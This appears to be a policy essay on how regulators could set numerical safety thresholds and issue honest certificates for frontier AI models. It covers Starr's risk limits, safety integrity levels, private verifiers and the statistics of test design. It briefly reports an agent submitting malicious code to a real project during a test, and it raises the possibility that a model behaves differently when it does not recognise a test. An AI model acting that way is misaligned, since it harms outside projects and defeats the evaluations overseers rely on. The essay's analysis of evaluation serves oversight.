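Even a regulator with all these powers has to decide how safe a system must be. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that foundation models (large general-purpose models) should meet the same established thresholds as other technology in defence and other safety-critical uses.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that society should decide how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers should then show whether a system stays within that limit. Developers tend to combine these two jobs. The division comes from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, comparable to the ordinary risks of daily life. In a country of 60 million, that would allow 6,000 deaths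 a year. Few voters would accept that many deaths from a chatbot, which supports Starr's view that engineers shouldn't set the limit alone.

Safety integrity levels, which engineers use to grade how reliably a protective function must work, illustrate what a usable threshold looks like. The lowest level allows the function to fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it has to act. The highest allows between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The sonar classifier's limit of 1 miss in 100 would fall on the boundary between the two lowest levels. Showing that a function meets even the 1 in 10,000 limit would take about 30,000 independent tests without a failure.

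The paper uses this standard to criticise frontier developers. Khlaaf and Myers West think a safety case should show that a system meets a threshold, so they object to Google DeepMind's framework, which used safety cases to help set the targets. They also criticise Anthropic, and the paper by Clymer and colleagues on types of safety argument, for making claims about avoiding "catastrophe" without giving a number or a precise definition. They do not accept average human performance as a substitute, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The UK Ministry of Defence, by contrast, lets a developer argue that AI carries no more risk than the people it replaces.

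They also argue that nobody can assess a model's safety in general. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and good scores on puzzles are likewise weak evidence that a model is safe for command and control. The comparison is persuasive for a complete system, but regulators also certify certain properties of engines separately, and the aircraft still needs its own approval. A frontier model could have a similar certificate if regulators could agree which properties to test.

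### Or do only the methods carry over?

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues come closest to the view that frontier AI should borrow the methods of safety engineering but not its numerical thresholds, because their template for cyber attacks states its threshold in words to avoid false precision.

The template predates Khlaaf and Myers West's paper, which does not discuss it. The paper does respond to a similar proposal by Habli and colleagues, some of whom developed AMLAS, the method the sonar team used. Khlaaf and Myers West say that the proposal makes general safety arguments easier to verify, but object that it still has no concrete threshold for a model to meet.

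Which side has the stronger case depends on the harm. Testers can count how often a planning assistant omits a collapsed bridge, so a headquarters should set a precise limit on such errors. Nobody can test a model often enough to show that it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with flight software. A society could still set that limit, but it would have to decide what to do when nobody can show whether a model meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West's position implies that nobody should then use the model where lives depend on it. People who want to carry over only the methods would let a decision-maker weigh an incomplete argument, but they should at least say who that person is and what would make her refuse.

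### Or does the public need new institutions?

Defence testers mainly ask whether a system serves its mission. They also look for danger to bystanders, such as a swimmer in front of the mine-hunting vessel, but they can assume a known user with a known purpose. A public model has unvetted users. Suppose its safeguards fail on 1 dangerous request in 10,000. If 200 vetted staff each make one such request by accident, there is about a 2 per cent chance that at least one of them will get a harmful answer. If strangers make a million such requests, about 100 will succeed, and the people who made those requests may intend to use the answers.

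In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups drew on this kind of concern and on models escaping human control. They argued that the summer's incidents called for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They wrote that voluntary transparency covers only what companies choose to disclose.

Supporters of licensed private verifiers also want new institutions but disagree about who should do the work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and freezing them would not work. He wants verifiers to compete and to answer for real outcomes. Daniel King, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, would also rather have verifiers judge each developer's framework than fix technical standards in law. The Washington Examiner's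 *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues against simply funding a government tester because "the tests don't exist yet".

That is a good argument for trying several approaches, but a weak one for letting developers choose among them. If developers pick their own verifiers, they may give the least work to those that find the most faults. A regulator could prevent this by assigning verifiers at random and checking some of their results itself.

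Khlaaf and Myers West are sceptical of the premise, because they consider claims about existential risk speculative and note that governments have dealt with the misuse of technology before. They wrote in April 2025, and the July 2026 test incident has since weakened the objection that the risk is speculative. An agent that submits malicious code to a real project is an observable hazard, although it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. But the incident also supports their view that context matters, because the outcome depended partly on how AISI had set up the test.

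These positions are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. A regulator could set numerical limits for harms that testers can count, require a reasoned argument about other harms, and have the legal power to stop a model that fails either test. Most of the remaining disagreement is about who should set the limits.

### What a certificate could truthfully say

The closest thing to a public approval so far is the Commerce Department's announcement of 30 June about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the department referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, roughly the risk that they reach the wrong hands, and said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export them. The decision permits export but does not certify that the models are safe.

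Suppose a regulator wants to issue something more informative for an invented model, version 4.1. The developer proposes: "This model is safe for general use." Independent testers have three pieces of evidence:

- They sent the model 3,000 requests for help with listed kinds of cyber attack, and it gave no useful help.
- They ran it as an agent on 300 independent simulated tasks of up to eight hours, and it took no harmful action against outsiders.
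- A red team with ordinary user access spent 400 hours trying to defeat the safeguards and failed.

The developer then proposes a narrower claim, that fewer than 1 dangerous cyber request in 1,000 succeeds. The arithmetic would be right if the 3,000 test requests were independent, but the testers wrote 100 different requests and worded each one 30 ways. If results within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3, or 9.7. The 3,000 requests then provide about as much information as 309 independent ones, which supports a limit of about 1 in 100.

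The 300 agent tasks also support a limit of about 1 in 100, provided the model would have acted the same way outside a test. Nobody can yet guarantee that, so the certificate has to state the condition. The red team's failure doesn't support any rate, so the certificate can only describe what the team tried.

An honest certificate might therefore read:

> This certificate applies to version 4.1 with safeguards version 12, on the developer's own service. For English requests like those tested, the model gives useful help with the listed cyber attacks less than 1 time in 100. In simulated tasks like those tested, it takes harmful action against outsiders less than 1 time in 100, assuming it behaves the same when it does not recognise a test. Both limits hold with 95 per cent confidence. A red team with ordinary user access did not defeat the safeguards in 400 hours. The testers did not examine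 biological weapons, other languages, longer tasks or copies that customers have retrained. The certificate does not show that the model is suitable for any particular job. It lapses after six months, after any material change to the model or its safeguards, or when anyone demonstrates a reliable way around the safeguards. The official named below has accepted the remaining risk and published her reasons.

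The official might well refuse to sign. If people make 100,000 such requests a year, almost 1,000 could succeed without contradicting the certificate, and she may consider that far too many. She could ask for more varied tests, which are much cheaper to produce than sea mines, or require the developer to identify the customers who use the most dangerous features.

A hospital or an army headquarters could use the certificate to rule out models with obvious weaknesses, then run its own tests on discharge letters or intelligence reports. If the developer published the weights, the regulator could not issue the certificate for downloaded copies, because it covers only the developer's own service and anyone running a copy could leave out the safeguards.
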